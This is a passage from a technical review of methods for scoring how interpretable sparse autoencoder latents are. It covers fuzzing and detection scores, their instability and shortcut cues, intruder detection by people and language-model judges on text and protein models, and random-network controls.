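The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations are concise but often don't fit weaker ones, while those based on a wider sample can be too broad to be informative. Some latents may also be hard to describe in words. When they strengthened one latent, the model wrote words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate this latent have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

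van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored about 250 latents from each of two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and about 0 if its old score reveals nothing about the new one. These are the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M:

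| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writing the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

When new examples were drawn, the ten latents with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so the problem mainly affects researchers who want to pick out particular latents. But differences between types of autoencoder were small compared with the effects of these choices.

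A high score can be misleading too. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with their descriptions. Most of the activating texts had been cut so that the middle token had the strongest activation and was therefore marked. In the other kind of text, the middle token was almost never marked. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

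Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the non-activating texts were instead placed at random, the rule would still score 88.0%. The language models rarely followed the cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, so their scores may still be sound. Chen recommends reporting the best result a rule can achieve without the description, and checking that the score drops sharply when descriptions are swapped between latents.

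### Intruder detection on latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the description altogether. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating texts from others, whether or not the meaning fits into a sentence. To measure this, they adapted the 2009 word intrusion test, replacing the words with short texts. They trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and made each question as follows:

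1. Collect texts that activate the latent, rank them by strength and divide them into ten deciles.
2. Pick one decile at random and draw four texts of 32 tokens from it. Mark the tokens that activate the latent.
3. Draw the intruder from texts that activate other latents but not this one. Mark random tokens in it, about as many as in an average activating text.
4. Shuffle the five texts and ask which one is the intruder.

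For a latent that activates on idioms, a shortened, made-up question might look like this, with the marked tokens in bold:

1. He was **over the moon** when the letter came.
2. They would argue **till the cows come home**.
3. The committee **will** publish its **report** in **March**.
4. There is more to this town **than meets the eye**.
5. She said the exam was **a piece of cake**.

The third text is the intruder. A list of single words could not show this theme, because "cows" and "moon" have little in common outside their idioms. Paulo and Belrose use whole passages because many latents activate on several tokens, often next to each other.

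The intruder must activate other latents, just as an intruding word must rank high on another dimension. This rule probably excludes very little here, because these autoencoders keep 32 latents active on every token. The intruder also must not activate the tested latent at all, which is stricter than the corresponding rule for words.

A latent's score is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the deciles. Guessing yields 20%. On 56 latents, people found the intruder 65% of the time, rising to 78% when the texts came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

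The people who took the test were the authors. They mixed questions about different latents so that they wouldn't learn a latent's theme from one question to the next, and they did not know which decile the texts came from. But they had designed the test and knew what latents tend to respond to, so crowd workers might well score lower. For most latents, a person answered only 10 to 20 questions. With 15 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the average across latents is far more reliable than the score of any one latent.

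### How well language models match the people

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to several language models, with 50 or 100 questions per latent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of the people. With 56 latents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.91. People's scores are also noisy, so even a perfect substitute for them would probably have reached only about 0.9. The result is much stronger evidence than researchers had for the automated word tests, which either compared only two embeddings or predicted precision on single topics with a correlation of about 0.6.

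The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of several scores with people's accuracy on the same latents:

| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Intruder detection, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding scoring | 0.48 |

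The people were doing intruder detection, so the lower correlations for fuzzing and detection may reflect the different task as well as bad descriptions. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8b, found only 27% of the intruders, so a model needs a certain level of ability to be useful as a judge.

People mostly found more intruders than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that Claude isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. A newer, more capable model might rely on such patterns, so anyone using one as the judge would have to compare its results with people's again.

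Two people's scores on 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87, though each latent got only three to five questions. Scores based on so few questions would normally be too noisy to agree this well, so the two people probably answered the same questions. If so, the correlation shows that they interpreted the questions similarly, but not that a different set of questions would rank the latents the same way.

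The last method in the table, example embedding scoring, replaces the language model with a much smaller one that turns each text into a vector. For a new text q that activates the latent, it calculates

Δ = (average cosine of q with activating texts) − (average cosine of q with non-activating texts)

For a new text that does not activate the latent, the two averages swap places. If the activating texts share a theme that the small model can represent, both differences should be positive. The method resembles DistRatio but avoids its circularity because the distances come from a separate embedding. It is fast, but its scores match people's poorly. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model represents the whole passage and doesn't use the marks. Two passages about football could then have similar embeddings even if the latent activates only on "the".

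### Weak activations and mixed deciles

Drawing texts from every decile addresses the objection that the top words may not represent the rest of a dimension. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest, but it was still clearly above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weakest decile.

However, the four activating texts in a question always come from the same decile. A latent that responds to lawyers when strongly active and to motorcycles when weakly active could pass the test in every decile, because no question would show both themes. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second experiment in which all five texts activate the latent but one comes from a different decile. If a latent detects one thing, texts from different deciles should look alike, and the judge should pick the intruder only 20% of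 the time. If it measures the degree of something, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than close ones, whichever decile supplies the intruder.

With Llama 3.1 70b as the judge, the results fit neither prediction. The judge found a text from the weakest decile among four from the strongest decile 51% of the time. When one strongly activating text was placed among four weak ones, the judge was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not simple detectors of a single thing. They don't explain the asymmetry. One possibility is that weakly activating texts have little in common, so the strong example looks like the most typical of the five and the judge picks one of the others.

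### Proteins: thresholds and shortcuts

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, by Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook, applies Paulo and Belrose's test to Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues, so the "texts" are stretches of 33 residues with the activating ones marked. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered between 24 and 54 questions for each of 141 latents.

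The number of latents that count as interpretable depends heavily on the criterion. Only 17 of the 141 latents (12%) reached an accuracy of 0.5, the threshold that Jedryszek and Crook use, but 61 (43%) scored significantly above the chance level of 0.2 at the 5% level. A latent with 42 questions, the median number, passes this significance test with 14 correct answers, or 33% accuracy. At most about seven latents should pass by luck alone, so most of the 61 probably do have some pattern that the judge can use.

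The significance test shows only whether the judge does better than guessing, and it gets easier to pass as the number of questions grows. With 1,000 questions, a latent would pass with an accuracy of 23%, which is too low to call it clear. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it measures clarity, but it can exclude meaningful latents. For example, one latent with an accuracy of 0.42 favoured places where proteins bind zinc. Among residues that can bind zinc, those that activated the latent were about six times as likely as average to be at a known zinc-binding site.

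Jedryszek and Crook also checked what the judge was responding to. A simple rule that compares only the marked amino acids found 36.3% of the intruders, while Claude found 34.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with this rule. In 150 questions, the most common marked amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other four examples, and Claude's accuracy on these was only 15%. The test therefore mostly detected latents that favour one amino acid. Favouring one amino acid is a real property of a latent, but detecting it does not show that the judge recognised anything about a protein's structure or function. The prompt probably increased Claude's reliance on amino acid identity by telling it to consider that first.

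The marks can reveal the intruder, as they did in Chen's fuzzing data. If the tester matches only the number of marks and places them at random, picking the example without a mark in the middle finds 80.4% of the protein intruders. Jedryszek and Crook copied the pattern of marks from another activating example, which reduced the success rate of a rule based only on the marks' positions to 20.4%, or about chance. Paulo and Belrose placed the intruder's marks at random. Their texts may not have been centred on the strongest activation, so the middle-mark rule might not work on them. But random marks are usually scattered, while an idiom's marks are next to each other, and a judge could notice the difference without understanding the theme.

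The test's settings can also make an interpretable latent look uninterpretable. Jedryszek and Crook first limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, and Claude scored near chance on every latent they tried. Suspicious of this result, they tested 20 latents already known to respond to a single amino acid. Claude's accuracy on these was 17% with the 16-token limit and 97% with a 512-token limit. Without these known cases, they could easily have concluded that the network had no interpretable latents.

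### Choosing between images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a related test for image-recognition networks. Participants saw reference images that strongly activate one feature of a network, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the references were synthetic images generated to activate the feature as much as possible, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when the references were natural photographs.

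This task is easier than finding an intruder because participants know that all the reference images belong together. In an intrusion test, the judge has to work out the theme from a set that includes the intruder.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses, each with a confidence rating and a reaction time. They found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how easily people interpret it. In the word embedding studies, by contrast, sparse methods did consistently better, but the comparison is loose because those studies compared whole methods rather than units within one network.

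Zimmermann and Brendel later worked with David Klindt on measuring interpretability without human participants. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clear a component's example images are and how many concepts they mix. In user studies, these measures often did better than the participants. They may therefore share a drawback of very capable language models, scoring components highly for themes that people can't see.

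### What the new test inherited

This is how the designs compare:

| | Chang and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Jedryszek and Crook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension tested | topic | embedding dimension | latent of a language model | latent of a protein model |
| Items shown | six words | five words | five texts with marked tokens | five protein segments with marked residues |
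| Sampling of related items | five most probable words | four highest-ranked words | four random texts from one decile | four random segments from one decile |
| Judge | eight crowd workers | three crowd workers | the authors, and language models | a language model |
| Questions per dimension | one, with small variations | one | 10 to 20 for most latents (people), 50 or 100 (models) | 24 to 54 |
| Score | share of judges who find the intruder | majority vote | share of correct answers, averaged over deciles | share of correct answers, with a threshold of 0.5 |

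The older studies asked several people one question about each dimension, while the newer ones ask one judge many questions, so a single badly chosen intruder no longer decides the score. But asking more questions doesn't remove the judge's biases. In the protein study, for example, Claude found 28% of the intruders shown first in the list and 40% of those shown last. Shuffling kept this bias from favouring particular latents, but more questions would not correct Claude's reliance on the identity of amino acids.

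Paulo and Belrose name the 2009 test and a 2025 paper by Klindt and colleagues as their inspiration, and cite the *SPINE* study as an earlier application of the test to sparse word embeddings. They also say that the choice between two images inspired example embedding scoring. Fuzzing and detection come instead from the simulation method of Bills and colleagues. They resemble an intrusion test because a judge must separate activating from non-activating examples, but the judge is given the theme in advance.

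*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of autoencoders trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, lists Adly Templeton as first author. Someone of the same name wrote *Word Equations* at Williams College and tested its embeddings with word intrusion. They may be the same person, but this is unconfirmed. The Anthropic study used a different kind of score, in which a language model rates how well a description fits the activating text.

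### Random networks as a control

A readable latent may reflect the text a network was given rather than anything the network learned. This would fit the high scores that Heap and colleagues often obtained from randomised networks. They suggest that language has a sparse structure, since most words and concepts are absent from most texts, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. The gap in scores between trained and randomised versions was wider in their smallest model (70 million parameters) than in their largest (6.9 billion).

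Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range of words, as measured by the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens. A latent that activates only on "dogs" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In randomised networks, the entropy did not rise from layer to layer. They claim only that the average score doesn't reveal anything extra that autoencoders find in trained networks, not that autoencoders find nothing extra.

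*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A language model using the descriptions classified texts correctly 88% of the time for this version and 90% for a normal autoencoder.

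This control is only partly random, because it leaves the autoencoder plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in the network's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the part of the autoencoder that determines which texts activate a latent, only about 30% of the latents scored above 70%. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that autoencoders with entirely random weights scored far below trained ones. So an autoencoder has to learn something to produce readable latents, though the network whose activations it encodes may not need to have learned anything.

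Controls of this kind are also useful for lists of words. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an automatic score for whether a set of tokens forms a coherent group. It used two methods to read out these sets from directions in a language model's weights. Most directions scored no better than those of a random matrix. One method produced higher-scoring sets even from random matrices, so comparing the methods without this control would have greatly exaggerated its advantage.

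Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues used intruder detection, but it probably has the same weakness. If a latent activates only on "dogs", all four activating texts have that word marked, and the judge will find the intruder whether or not the network was trained. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing protein intruders with the same marked amino acid as the other examples. The equivalent for text would be an intruder in which the same word is marked but the latent is inactive. If a latent responds to "bank" only in passages about money, the intruder could be a passage about a river bank, and the judge would have to recognise the context to find it. No such intruder exists for a latent that activates on every "dogs", so the tester could count that latent separately as a single-word detector.
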